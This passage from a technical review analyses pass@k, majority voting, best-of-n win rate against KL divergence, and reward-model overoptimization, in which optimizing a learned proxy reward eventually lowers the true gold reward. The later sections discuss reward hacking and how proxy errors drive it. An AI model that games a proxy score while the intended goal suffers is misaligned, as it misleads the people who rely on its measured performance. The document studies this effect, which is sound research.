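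Shah and colleagues apply the formula to pass@k, treating k correlated attempts as k/(1 + (k − 1)ρ) independent ones. They call this a crude heuristic, and it can be badly wrong. The three imaginary benchmarks below all have an average success rate of 0.5 and a correlation of 1/3.

| Success rates on the benchmark | pass@2 | pass@10 | pass@100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the problems at 0.21, half at 0.79 | 0.667 | 0.953 | 1.000 |
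| Uniform between 0 and 1 | 0.667 | 0.909 | 0.990 |
| One sixth at 0, two thirds at 0.5, one sixth at 1 | 0.667 | 0.833 | 0.833 |
| Heuristic | 0.646 | 0.823 | 0.870 |

The average and the correlation determine pass@2, but pass@k for larger k depends on the whole distribution of p, especially on the problems where p is close to zero. The heuristic allows at most three effective attempts here, so its estimate can never exceed 0.875, but the uniform benchmark passes that level at k = 8.

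Majority voting has a similar problem. Liu considers questions with two possible answers and calculates the highest and lowest voting accuracy consistent with a given average and correlation. When the average is 0.5 and ρ is 0.1, the possible accuracies span 4.5 percentage points with three votes and 90 points with infinitely many. Two attempts per question can still be enough to tell whether a third would help. Three votes are certain to beat one if pairs with exactly one correct answer are more than twice as common as pairs with none.

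### Telling difficulty from dependence

On the earlier benchmark, where p is uniform between 0 and 1, the failure rate after k independent attempts is 1/(k + 1). A benchmark on which all problems are identical can produce the same pass@k curve if attempts come in sessions. The attempts in a session share something, such as a randomly chosen prompt or opening paragraph, that gives the session its own success rate. If these rates are also uniform between 0 and 1 and the experimenter runs one session per problem, the average failure rate is again 1/(k + 1) at every k.

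Starting a new session distinguishes the two benchmarks. If the experimenter splits ten attempts at a problem into two sessions of five, the failure rate on the first benchmark is still 1/11, or 9.1%. On the second, it is (1/6)², or 2.8%, because both sessions have to fail.

In the general design, the experimenter runs several sessions on each problem, makes several attempts in each session, and records how often pairs of attempts are both correct.

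| Where the two attempts come from | Problems differ in difficulty | Sessions differ |
|---|---|---|
| Same session | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Same problem, different sessions | 1/3 | 1/4 |
| Different problems | 1/4 | 1/4 |

The top row minus the middle row is the variance between sessions, and the middle row minus the bottom row is the variance between problems. The rest of the total variance, s(1 − s), is the randomness of individual attempts. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, express the result as two correlations. The between-problem correlation ρ_b is the problems' share of the total variance, and the within-problem correlation ρ_w is the sessions' share of what remains. Two attempts in the same session then have correlation

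ρ = ρ_b + (1 − ρ_b)ρ_w.

Each session needs at least two attempts. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) makes the same point about benchmarks scored by a language model, where a single run of each combination of system, question and judge can't separate a real interaction from noise between runs. If sessions use different prompts, the prompts must also pose the same task, as *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) states. If sessions share nothing beyond a fixed prompt and settings, "session" is only a label, so the variance between sessions should be zero.

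Nitarach (2026), in *Model Capability Dominates*, tried to measure dependence from a single group of attempts per problem. The report covers a mathematics competition for AI systems, and its method compares the share of pairs in which both attempts are correct with the square of the observed accuracy. If v of N attempts are correct, the estimated correlation is

[v(v − 1)/(N(N − 1)) − (v/N)²] / [(v/N)(1 − v/N)] = −1/(N − 1).

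The number of correct attempts cancels out of the estimate, which always equals −1/(n − 1) for n attempts. Three attempts give −0.5 and sixteen give −0.067, and all nineteen values that Nitarach reports have this form. Nitarach took them as evidence that there was no correlation left for more varied prompts to remove, and Bay and Yearick cite the report to support the claim that high-temperature sampling largely decorrelates errors. Because the estimates depend only on the number of attempts, they provide no evidence for or against either claim.

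### Bay and Yearick's measurements

Bay and Yearick analysed two sets of sampling logs. One was the set that Brown and colleagues released, with 10,000 attempts per problem. The other, released by Beeching, Tunstall and Rush in 2024, contains five sessions of 256 attempts at each of 500 mathematics problems, all from one small model at a temperature of 0.8. (Temperature controls how random the sampling is, and a higher value gives unlikely tokens more chance.)

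| Benchmark and model | Between-problem correlation | pass@k | Majority-vote accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 0.47 | 1.00 at k = 10,000 | 0.87 |
| GSM8K, Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 0.41 | 1.00 at k = 10,000 | 0.97 |
| MATH, Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 0.48 | 0.98 at k = 10,000 | not calculated |
| MATH, Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 0.61 | 0.98 at k = 10,000 | not calculated |
| MATH-500, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.40 | 0.88 at k = 256 | 0.45 |

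With between-problem correlations this high, 10,000 attempts at one problem give about as much information about benchmark accuracy as two independent observations. Someone who wants a more precise benchmark score should therefore add problems. Bay and Yearick agree that this limit doesn't apply to pass@k.

Across the five sessions, the within-problem correlation was 0.0007, with a 95% interval from 0.0005 to 0.0009. The attempts were fresh samples from a fixed prompt at fixed settings, so the correlation should be near zero, although Bay and Yearick call them "dependent" draws. Measuring it still helps check the sampling software, because reused random numbers could have produced a much larger value. The interval excludes zero, the value expected under exact independence, but the effect is small. For estimating a problem's success rate, 256 attempts would be as informative as about 217 independent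 ones. The result can't be extended to attempts that share a half-written solution or a randomly chosen prompt.

Bay and Yearick also report that the pooled correlation, 0.401, matches the 0.402 they get by combining the two components. This match follows almost entirely from algebra, since all the numbers come from the same attempts.

Their explanation for the gap between pass@k and voting holds even when attempts are independent. As the number of attempts grows, each answer's share of the votes approaches its probability, so voting selects the model's most common answer. Voting accuracy therefore levels off at the share of problems whose most common answer is correct. If the right answer to a problem has probability 0.3 and one wrong answer has 0.4, pass@k approaches 1 while voting accuracy falls from 0.3 toward 0. If the wrong answers are instead seven with probability 0.1 each, voting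 accuracy also approaches 1.

Scattered errors matter a great deal in the MATH-500 log. The model was right more than half the time on only 20% of problems, but voting got 45% right, so more than half of its successes came from problems on which most attempts were wrong. Voting accuracy levelled off at about 64 attempts. For the median problem, the effective number of different answers (one divided by the probability that two attempts give the same answer) was about thirteen. The concentration of answers affects how quickly voting settles, while its final accuracy depends on whether the most common answer to each problem is correct.

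The ceiling is a theorem, so a plateau can't confirm it. Bay and Yearick use 0.45 both as the observed plateau and as the share of problems whose most common answer is correct. A held-out forecast would use each problem's most common answer in four sessions to predict the vote in the fifth, but success would show only that the answer distributions were stable. The ceiling doesn't apply to best-of-n with a good scorer, because the scorer can pick a correct answer that few attempts gave.

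### Forecasting the vote

Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning*, tested whether the correlation between attempts can predict voting accuracy. They had three models write 32 solutions to each of 100 GSM8K questions and repeated this with five random seeds. They counted a vote as correct if more than half of the 32 solutions were right, and gave half credit for a tie. This is stricter than checking whether the most common answer is right.

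Their main model assumes that p follows a Beta distribution, which they fit using only the average accuracy and the correlation. The rival model, which they call independence, gives every question the same p. For Qwen2.5-7B with 32 votes, the rival predicted 100% accuracy, but the observed accuracy was 81.9%. For Mistral-7B, it predicted 20.6%, but the observed accuracy was 42.4%. The Beta model's predictions were within 1.5 points of the observed accuracy for all three language models.

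The comparison supports the theory of mixed difficulty over a single shared p, which the pass@k curves had already ruled out. It does not show that attempts are dependent, because Yu and colleagues state that the solutions to each question are independent, and the rival leaves out differences in difficulty.

They also fitted the Beta distribution to four attempts at each question in one half of the set and used it to predict 32-vote accuracy on the held-out half. The average error was between 3.3 and 4.8 points, compared with 18 to 24 for the rival. Each half had only about 50 different questions, so chance differences between the halves could alone produce an error as large as the Beta model's, and this test can't detect smaller faults in that model. On Qwen3.5-9B, a newer model that reasons at length before answering, the Beta model's error was at most 1.7 points and the rival's was about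 3.

Their finding that 32 attempts reach 96–98% of the 1/ρ limit is weaker evidence. They calculated the effective number from the formula, so any correlation near 0.5 gives this result at n = 32.

### Experiments that change diversity

Yu and colleagues also compared eight attempts with the same prompt to eight attempts with different ones, such as "use algebraic equations" and "work backwards", on 12 benchmarks and five models. With different prompts, the correlation fell in 55 of 60 combinations of model and benchmark, by 16% on average, and in 37 of them the 95% interval for the change was entirely below zero. Yet the average change in voting accuracy was less than two points in every subject area, with gains in some and losses in others.

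The new prompts often also changed the accuracy of single attempts. For Qwen2.5-7B on GSM8K, the correlation fell from 0.59 to 0.31, but single-attempt accuracy fell from 79.2% to 70.7% and voting accuracy fell by one to two points. On DROP, a reading test, single-attempt accuracy rose from 56.0% to 64.8% and voting accuracy rose by about 15 points. The correlation fell because a question that is hard with one prompt can be easier with another. The attempts remain independent given the question and their prompts, so the lower correlation isn't evidence of a change in dependence. The comparison also used only eight attempts, so it gives one point on each voting curve and can't show how the curve's shape changes.

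Shah and colleagues trained a model to follow numbered strategies and then gave each of the k attempts a different number. On GSM8K, this raised pass@k for Qwen2.5-7B by 3.4% on average without lowering pass@1, but one of the other models they trained, a distilled reasoning model, got worse. Training also changed the success rates, so the gain can't be credited to assigning different strategies alone. Comparing three ways of running the trained model would isolate that effect: one random strategy for all attempts, a new random strategy for each attempt, and every strategy once. For best-of-n, *On the Effect of Sampling Diversity in Scaling LLM Inference* (2025) likewise reports that how much varied prompts help depends on the task.

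Temperature can change a pass@k curve without making the attempts dependent on each other. On one problem, pass@k rises with the chance that a single attempt succeeds, so the temperature that maximizes that chance is best for every k. On a benchmark, hard problems account for more of the remaining failures as k grows. If a higher temperature helps those problems proportionally more, the best temperature rises with k. *When Does the Best Sampling Temperature Rise with the Budget?* (2026) proves this under certain conditions, including that attempts are independent given the problem.

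The measured curves fit this account. In *On the Role of Temperature Sampling in Test-Time Scaling* (2025), different temperatures gave Qwen3-4B similar results on the AIME 2025 mathematics competition at small k, but the gaps were larger at k = 1,024. Combining temperatures added 13.3 points, or four questions out of thirty, over a default temperature of 0.6. Part of that gain may come from the choice of default, since *One Temperature to Rule Them All?* (2026) finds that mixing temperatures is usually only modestly better than a single temperature tuned for each k.

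Nitarach varied temperature and prompts in the competition and found little effect on voting. Scores at the four temperatures fell between 37 and 40 out of 50. However, most settings had only one run, and scores from repeated runs of the unchanged system had a standard deviation of 1.7 points, so the experiment could have detected only a large difference.

Bay and Yearick propose, but have not run, a fuller test that would vary temperature and prompts, with at least 200 problems and 256 or more attempts at each problem in every setting. They predict that settings with less concentrated answers will have a higher voting plateau, but their theorem doesn't imply this. If a wrong answer falls from 60% of attempts to 40% and the right one rises from 20% to 30%, the answers are more varied but the vote still settles on the wrong one. The plateau rises only if the right answer becomes the most common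 on more problems, so a flat result would be evidence against diversity as a way to improve voting, but not against the existence of a ceiling.

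## Win rate against KL divergence

Researchers often compare methods by plotting win rate against KL divergence, since a low KL divergence suggests that a model has kept its other abilities. If samples are independent and the proxy is the judge, the best-of-n curve is also fixed by arithmetic, so it can't support any theory of why gold reward falls.

### A curve with no constants to fit

Each answer's proxy score can be replaced with its rank u, the probability that a fresh answer from the reference policy scores lower. If different answers never get the same score and each answer is very improbable, u is uniform between 0 and 1 for answers from that policy. The best of n answers ranks below u only if all n do, which has probability u^n, so the density of the selected answer's rank is n·u^(n−1).

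An answer of rank u beats a newly sampled answer with probability u, so the average rank of the selected answer equals the win rate as judged by the proxy, n/(n + 1).

The density of u was 1 before selection, so selection multiplies the probability of an answer by n·u^(n−1). KL divergence is the average logarithm of that factor over the selected answers,

∫₀¹ n·u^(n−1) · log(n·u^(n−1)) du = log n + (n − 1) ∫₀¹ n·u^(n−1) · log u du = log n − (n − 1)/n,

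because the last integral equals −1/n. Eliminating n gives KL = log(w/(1 − w)) + 1/w − 2, where w is the win rate. The equation contains nothing to fit.

Even a scorer that gives each text a random number produces this curve. If the same scorer judges the results, best-of-16 wins 94% of the time, although its answers are no better than single samples. Points on the curve therefore confirm only that samples are independent and ties are rare. If all n samples shared one randomly chosen prompt that affected their scores, a fresh answer from a new prompt would beat all of them more often than once in n + 1 trials, and the win rate would fall below the formula's value. A plot that takes its KL values from the formula is an even weaker test, since only the win rate is measured.

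*BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* derives the highest win rate that any policy can reach at a given KL divergence. The optimal policy multiplies each answer's probability by a factor proportional to e^(cu), where a larger c means stronger selection. This is exponential tilting, applied to ranks. The proof rests on an identity that *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) states for any reward. Here it becomes

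average rank − KL(policy from reference)/c = constant − KL(policy from tilted policy)/c.

The last KL divergence is zero only for the tilted policy, so no other policy with the same KL divergence from the reference has a higher average rank. The tilted policy has a win rate of w = 1/(1 − e^(−c)) − 1/c and a KL divergence from the reference of cw − log((e^c − 1)/c).

| n | KL divergence (nats) | Best-of-n win rate | Highest possible win rate at that KL |
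|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.636 | 80.0% | 80.4% |
| 16 | 1.835 | 94.12% | 94.13% |
| 64 | 3.175 | 98.46% | 98.46% |

The gap is largest at n = 2, where best-of-n wins 66.7% of the time and the optimal policy wins 67.6%. The last column is also an upper bound on the win rate judged by the gold reward, because the proof holds for any ranking of the answers. But best-of-n comes close to that bound only if the proxy ranks answers almost as the gold reward does.

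### When answers repeat

A real answer can have substantial probability. If its probability is 0.1, it covers a tenth of the scale of ranks, and selection multiplies that probability by the average of n·u^(n−1) over that tenth. Averaging evens out the factors and lowers the KL divergence, so log n − (n − 1)/n is only an upper bound, as Beirami and colleagues show in *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy*. In *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, Mroueh (2024) extended the proof to cases where several answers share a score.

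Suppose a model has only two possible answers, each with probability ½, and the scorer prefers one of them. Best-of-n returns the worse answer only if all n samples are worse, which has probability 2^(−n). The KL divergence is log 2 − h(2^(−n)), where h(q) = −q log q − (1 − q) log(1 − q). The better answer beats a fresh answer half the time and ties with it half the time. If a tie counts as half a win, the win rate of best-of-n is 0.75 − ½·2^(−n).

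| n | Exact KL | KL from the formula | Estimated KL | Exact win rate | n/(n + 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.131 | 0.193 | 0.179 | 0.625 | 0.667 |
| 4 | 0.459 | 0.636 | 0.499 | 0.719 | 0.800 |
| 16 | 0.693 | 1.835 | 0.693 | 0.750 | 0.941 |
| 64 | 0.693 | 3.175 | 0.693 | 0.750 | 0.985 |

The exact KL approaches log 2, or 0.693, and the win rate approaches 0.75. The formula's value keeps growing because the formula assumes there is always a better answer to find.

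The estimates in the table come from a replacement formula that Beirami and colleagues propose. It depends only on n and ε, the probability that the reference policy gives to the returned answer. When nε is small, it agrees with the usual formula, and when nε is large, it gives log(1/ε). They conjecture, but have not proved, that its average is never below the true KL. The conjecture held in tens of thousands of random numerical cases.

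The error of the usual formula is at most 2n(n − 1) times the probability that two independently sampled answers are identical. If that probability is one in a million, the error at n = 16 is below 0.0005 nats. The error becomes large once n is well above 1/ε, where ε is the probability of sampling the top-scoring answer.

In one of their constructed examples, L answers are equally likely, and the exact KL stops rising at around n = L. In another, the best of five answers has probability 0.0001 and the other four are equally likely. The KL levels off near log 4, then climbs again around n = 10,000, when the samples begin to include the best answer.

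The researchers then tested the 9-billion-parameter language model Gemma 2 on four prompts. For prompts whose answers varied little, such as "What is the capital of France?", the usual formula was already loose at about n = 20. The new estimator stayed close to a tighter upper bound based on 100 samples. The scorer rewarded either probable answers or short ones, and the researchers describe the prompts as cherry-picked, so these results don't show how often the formula is badly wrong.

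A plot that uses the formula overstates the KL divergence of best-of-n, which makes the method look less efficient than it is. Correcting the error could therefore overturn a finding that best-of-n does worse than another method, but not a finding that it does better.

### What equal KL leaves undecided

No formula determines the gold-judged win rate at a given KL, so measuring it can separate theories. Suppose four methods use the same proxy, each tuned to a KL of 1.835 nats, the value for best-of-16. The first is best-of-16, and the second tilts the ranks as above. The third tilts the raw scores, multiplying each answer's probability by a factor proportional to e^(βr) for score r. This is the ideal solution of reinforcement learning that maximizes average score minus a KL penalty. The fourth, which Beirami and colleagues call rewind-and-repeat, keeps sampling until an answer reaches the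 top 16% of proxy ranks. If a fresh answer passes this threshold with probability a, the method's KL divergence is log(1/a) and its proxy-judged win rate is 1 − a/2.

Suppose also that the scores follow a normal distribution and that the proxy ranks answers correctly, except that the answers it ranks in the top 1% are actually the worst. The gold-judged win rate is then the proxy-judged win rate plus 0.01, minus the probability of returning one of those answers.

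| Method, all at 1.835 nats | Proxy-judged win rate | Chance of an answer from the bad 1% | Gold-judged win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-16 | 94.1% | 14.9% | 80.3% |
| Tilting the ranks | 94.1% | 15.7% | 79.5% |
| Tilting the raw scores | 91.2% | 34.1% | 58.2% |
| Rewind-and-repeat | 92.0% | 6.3% | 86.8% |

Methods with the same KL can differ in gold reward. A theory in which gold reward depends only on KL would predict the same value throughout the last column. If the proxy overrated a fixed share of answers at every rank, instead of only at the top, the last column would have the same order as the proxy-judged win rates. So the order of the methods is evidence of where the proxy is wrong.

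Some pairs of methods are too similar for this test to separate. When two policies have the same KL from the reference and one is the tilt of the ranks, the divergence between them is c times the difference in their win rates, by the identity above. For best-of-16 and the tilt with the same KL, this divergence is 0.0019 nats. Pinsker's inequality limits how far two distributions can differ in the probability of any event, so the gold-judged win rates of these two policies can differ by at most 3.1 percentage points, whatever the gold reward is. At n = 64 the limit is 0.8 points.

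In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025) proposed Best-of-Poisson, a version of best-of-n that draws one candidate plus a Poisson-distributed number of others. At an equal average rank, its KL exceeds that of the policy that tilts the ranks by at most 0.007 nats, so the gold-judged win rates of the two policies can differ by at most about 6 percentage points. Khalaf and colleagues calculated the KL from the exact densities, assuming no ties.

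Best-of-n is sometimes further than this from the solution of KL-constrained reinforcement learning. Mroueh bounds the divergence between the two for rewards within a fixed range, but the bound has a factor that grows exponentially with the strength of the tilt. For scores spread evenly over the range, it is about 10^20 nats at n = 16, which is too large to be useful. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) derives a limit for the divergence per token, but even a tiny divergence per token can add up over a long answer.

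Reinforcement learning can also produce a KL divergence that varies across questions. Best-of-16 has a KL divergence of 1.835 nats on every question if answers don't repeat. A trained model with the same average could have 3.67 nats on half of the questions and zero on the rest. Even if it won every comparison on the first half, its proxy-judged win rate would be only 75%. A fair comparison therefore has to match KL on each question, not just on average.

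### Measurements at matched KL

*Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) cites earlier findings that best-of-n often achieves a better trade-off between win rate and KL divergence than KL-regularized reinforcement learning does. The optimality theorem predicts this whenever the same scorer selects and judges the answers, so comparisons that use one scorer for both provide no evidence about gold reward.

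*BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* reports experiments with Pythia-2.8b on dialogue and summarization. A model trained to imitate best-of-n had a better win rate for its KL than models trained with DPO or IPO, which learn directly from pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The same reward model supplied the preferences and scored the results, so there was no gap between proxy and gold reward. DPO and IPO models with comparable win rates nearly doubled the average length of the answers, which the KL estimated from samples captured poorly. Comparing models at the same estimated KL can therefore hide differences that a human judge would notice immediately.

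Large differences in scale also make comparison difficult. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that online reinforcement learning uses much more KL than best-of-n does. Best-of-n would need about 10^22 samples to reach 50 nats, so the two methods can be compared at equal KL only early in training.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, came closer to the needed test. They generated 8,192 answers to each of 128 prompts and applied best-of-n and exponential tilting of the raw scores to the same pools. The gold reward model had 70 billion parameters, and the proxies had 0.6 to 4 billion. For each proxy, they found the highest gold reward each method reached and fitted this peak as a function of the amount of preference data used to train the proxy. The fits were similarly good for both methods, with R² values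 within 0.01 of each other. But each fit had its own constants, and each peak could occur at a different KL, so the similar fits don't show that the methods reach equal gold reward at equal KL.

The KL of best-of-n came from the formula log n − (n − 1)/n, but the KL of tilting was computed exactly on each pool. At large n, the formula gives a lower KL for best-of-n than an exact calculation would. If all 8,192 answers are drawn, best-of-n always returns the top answer in the pool, so its KL from the pool is log 8,192, or 9.0 nats, while the formula gives 8.0. The mismatch would disappear if both KLs were computed from the probabilities that each method assigns to the pooled answers. The same pools would then give gold-judged win rates at matched KL.

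*Reward Tilting via Semantic Noising* (2026) compares best-of-n with a trained model on molecules, and also takes the KL of best-of-n from the formula. The model tilted its output towards molecules with a high or low value of a predicted property. At strong tilts, best-of-n achieved the same change in that property with less KL, though it needed many samples for each molecule. The formula is good enough for this comparison because it gives an upper bound on the KL of best-of-n, so the true KL must also be below the trained model's. However, the predicted property was both the selection score and the measure of success, so this result was also judged by a proxy.

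*Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) studies a method that would be a useful addition to such experiments. The method draws n answers and picks one at random, with probabilities proportional to e^(λr). Raising n while lowering λ can hold KL constant while changing which ranks the method favours. Any resulting change in gold reward would refute the claim that KL alone determines it.

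### The square-root limit

Average reward has a different ceiling from win rate. Suppose that rewards under the reference policy have tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Mroueh shows that no policy can then raise the average reward by more than σ√(2·KL). The proof starts from an inequality that holds for every t > 0,

t · gain ≤ KL + log E[e^(t(r − r̄))],

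where r̄ is the average reward under the reference policy and E averages over that policy's answers. The assumption about tails limits the last term to t²σ²/2. Dividing by t and setting t = √(2·KL)/σ gives the result.

For best-of-n, the ceiling and the actual gains, in standard deviations of the score, are:

| n | Ceiling σ√(2·KL) | Gain with normal scores | Gain with exponential scores |
|---|---|---|---|
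| 4 | 1.13 | 1.03 | 1.08 |
| 16 | 1.92 | 1.77 | 2.38 |
| 64 | 2.52 | 2.34 | 3.74 |

When scores are normally distributed, tilting the raw scores reaches the ceiling exactly, so at 1.835 nats it raises the average score by 1.92 standard deviations, compared with 1.77 for best-of-16. Best-of-16 still has the higher win rate. Which method looks better at the same KL can therefore depend on whether the experimenter plots average reward or win rate.

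Exponential scores, which have a heavier upper tail, exceed the ceiling by n = 16. Because the theorem covers every algorithm, a violation means either that the tails are heavier than assumed or that the experimenter has underestimated σ or KL. With best-of-n and the usual formula, an underestimated KL is unlikely, because the formula can only overstate KL for independent samples. With reinforcement learning, the KL estimate is the first thing to check. For a class of heavier tails, Mroueh adds a term proportional to KL, so the permitted gain can grow almost linearly with KL.

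Staying under the ceiling is weak evidence for any theory, because the bound allows gold reward to rise and then fall, or never to change. The bound also limits how far average reward can fall below its starting value, but it still allows a large decline.

Mroueh also tries to account for the fall in gold reward. For best-of-n, if the proxy is always within a fixed distance of the gold reward, the gold gain is at most the square-root term plus an allowance for the proxy's error. Both terms grow with n, so this result doesn't predict a fall. For reinforcement learning, Mroueh subtracts a term proportional to the KL of the policy that would be optimal for the gold reward. That term can produce a decline, but it comes from assuming that the proxy's overestimation grows at least in proportion to that KL. Mroueh gives no independent way to predict the size of that overestimation.

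Aouad and colleagues derive a version for gold reward with a second ceiling, which depends on how many preference comparisons the proxy was trained on and doesn't rise with KL.

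## The fitted overoptimization curve and the explanation from preference data

A ceiling set by preference data would explain why best-of-n stops helping at some point, but it may not explain why gold reward falls. The usual reference point for both the plateau and the decline is the curve that Gao and colleagues fitted in 2022.

### A reward model in place of people

Human judgments are expensive, and measuring a whole curve takes many of them because the differences along it are small. Gao and colleagues used their 6-billion-parameter gold model instead. It labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the higher-scoring answer as preferred, and the researchers trained proxies of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90% of these labels. The answers came mostly from a 1.2-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 fine-tuned to follow instructions. Gold scores have mean 0 and variance 1 under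 the reference policy, so a gain of 1 is one standard deviation.

This setup measures the gap between the proxy and its labels, but not any gap between the labels and what people want. The researchers list this omission as its main limitation.

The smooth curves are averages over many questions. On a single question, the gold score can rise and fall as the number of answers grows. When the model was asked "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the answer with the highest proxy score among 10 was "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. Among 100 answers it was a passage about a tornado (−0.34), and among 30,000 it was a definition of a pothole (0.55). The highest proxy score rose throughout.

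### The formula and its peak

Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the reference policy. For best-of-n, Gao and colleagues found that the gain in gold reward follows

R(d) = d(α − βd) = α√KL − β·KL,

where α and β are fitted constants. The square-root term dominates at first and the linear term later. For reinforcement learning they used a different formula, R(d) = d(α − β log d).

The slope of the best-of-n curve is α − 2βd, so the curve peaks at d\* = α/(2β), where the gain is α²/(4β). The value α/(2β) is the position of the maximum, although a caption in the paper labels it the maximum score. The gain returns to zero at d = α/β, where the KL divergence is four times its value at the peak. For reinforcement learning, the curve peaks where log d = α/β − 1.

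The number of samples at the peak, n\*, satisfies log n\* − (n\* − 1)/n\* = d\*². For the illustrative values α = 1 and β = 0.25, d\* is 2, the KL divergence is 4 nats, and n\* is about 147.

| n | KL divergence (nats) | d | Gain in gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| 147 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

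The gain would not return to zero until n reached about 24 million.

The position of the peak is very sensitive to the constants, because n grows exponentially with the square of d. Lowering β by 10% moves n\* from 147 to 378. But under the original constants, using 378 samples instead of 147 reduces the gain by only about 1%, because the curve is flat near its peak. An experimenter can therefore estimate the height of a peak quite well even when the estimate of its position is poor.

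### Which parts were forecasts

Gao and colleagues fitted their best-of-n curves to data up to n = 1,000, and the curves forecast the held-out data up to n = 60,000 well. Raising n sixtyfold increases d by only 30%, from 2.43 to 3.16, but the forecast could still have failed. In the example above, the gain drops from 0.95 to 0.66 over that range, whereas a curve that levelled off would have stayed near 0.95.

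Extrapolation was an easier test for the reinforcement learning formula, because the researchers had rejected alternatives such as d(α − β log(1 + d)) partly for extrapolating worse. The formula they kept also has an infinite slope at d = 0, so it can't be right for very small amounts of training.

They did not find a satisfactory formula for the proxy reward. A straight line in d fitted poorly, and their fits underestimated the proxy reward at high KL.

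The trends in the constants are also fits. For best-of-n, α and β changed roughly linearly with the logarithm of the proxy's parameter count, and β fell as proxies grew. For reinforcement learning, a single value of α worked for every proxy size. Gao and colleagues used the best-of-n trends to calculate the peak gold reward for each proxy size, but they don't report a forecast for a size left out of the fit. They also excluded two proxies with fewer than 3 million parameters, which performed near chance and didn't follow the trend.

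More preference data raised gold reward and reduced overoptimization, but α and β did not follow as regular a trend. Below about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of all sizes were barely better than chance. Training for four passes over the same data was no better than training for one, but a single pass over four times as much data was much better. The number of different comparisons therefore seemed to matter, but the 2022 work did not give a law describing its effect.

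Gao and colleagues suggested a cause for the fall in gold reward. Suppose the proxy reward is the gold reward plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed. If the two have equal variance, half of every increase in proxy reward is a real increase in gold reward, however strong the selection. Noise of this kind reduces the gain in gold reward but never makes gold reward fall. They therefore expected the β term to come mainly from answers unlike the proxy's training data, where its scores are misleading. This was their interpretation of the fitted constants, and they ran no experiment to isolate the effect.

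### Does the curve hold elsewhere?

The rise and fall has appeared in other best-of-n experiments. In *Regularized Best-of-N Sampling with Minimum Bayes Risk Objective for Language Model Alignment* (2024), all the 1-billion-parameter proxies, trained on 1,000 to 4,000 examples, produced it when a 2.8-billion-parameter gold model scored the results. The pattern was weaker in text-to-image models. *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (2026) reports that accuracy over 398 prompts was still rising at n = 32. On hard prompts, it rose until about n = 120 and then stayed flat to 128. Accuracy declined only on prompts about new objects, where it peaked at n = 20 and was 0.6 points lower at n = 32. These results don't contradict the formula, because suitable constants can put the peak beyond the largest n tested.

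Gold reward need not fall when the proxy is imperfect. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a proxy that adds the same constant to every gold reward, which makes every score wrong but still ranks answers perfectly. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) credits Khalaf and colleagues with showing that the rise and fall is inevitable for a broad class of methods, but their own statement of the result also allows gold reward to rise throughout or fall throughout.

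They claim that gold reward has at most one turning point, provided only that it is bounded. Boundedness can't be enough. Suppose an answer is correct if its proxy rank is between 0.3 and 0.9 or above 0.999. Best-of-n accuracy is then 60% at n = 1, 72% at n = 2, 7% at n = 30 and 95% at n = 3,000, so the curve has two turning points. The formula of Gao and colleagues can't produce this curve with any constants, so its success on their data is evidence about how their proxies' errors were distributed.

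Best-of-n and reinforcement learning may not need separate formulas. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods such as DPO, with GPT-4's preferences as the gold standard. The reinforcement-learning formula had half the error of a quadratic in KL, but a quadratic in d, the shape of the best-of-n formula, did about as well as the reinforcement-learning formula. *RePO* (2025) reuses the reinforcement-learning formula but replaces d on the horizontal axis with the average margin by which the model prefers winning answers to losing ones.

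Two studies seem to differ on whether the size of the policy affects when it peaks. Gao and colleagues tried policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters, and both peaked at almost the same KL. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, trained story-writing models with online DPO, using judges that reason before they choose. The model with 8 billion parameters peaked at about step 130, the one with 4 billion at about step 320, and the two smaller ones at around step 460, near the end of the run. These results may not conflict, because a larger model might reach the same KL in fewer steps. Raychev and colleagues kept KL values, but they could no longer establish how all of them had been processed, and they do not offer their KL-curve fits as evidence.

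The 2022 law also implies that retraining the proxy during reinforcement learning helps. If training uses k proxies in succession, each for an equal share of the distance d, and the constants stay the same, the gold reward is βd·log k higher than with a single proxy. Going from one proxy to two should therefore help as much as going from two to four. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) found slower overoptimization, with diminishing gains per iteration. This is consistent with a logarithm, but also with most other curves that flatten.

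### A ceiling set by comparisons

In September 2026, Aouad and colleagues proposed a law for the missing variable, the number of comparisons M. In their model, each possible answer has a gold reward drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Each answer is relevant to a given question with probability p. M pairs of answers are fixed before the rewards or the question are known, and an annotator then marks the better answer in each pair. The annotator may always be right, or may make mistakes more often when the two rewards are close.

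The reference policy picks among the relevant answers without knowing anything about their rewards, so its average reward is μ. A second policy sees the annotator's labels and may move up to K nats from the reference policy. The theorem limits how much it can gain:

gain ≤ σ√(2·min(K, log(1 + 2pM))).

The part containing K limits how strongly the policy can select. This is the same square-root limit in KL as before, and it would apply even if the policy were chosen with every reward known.

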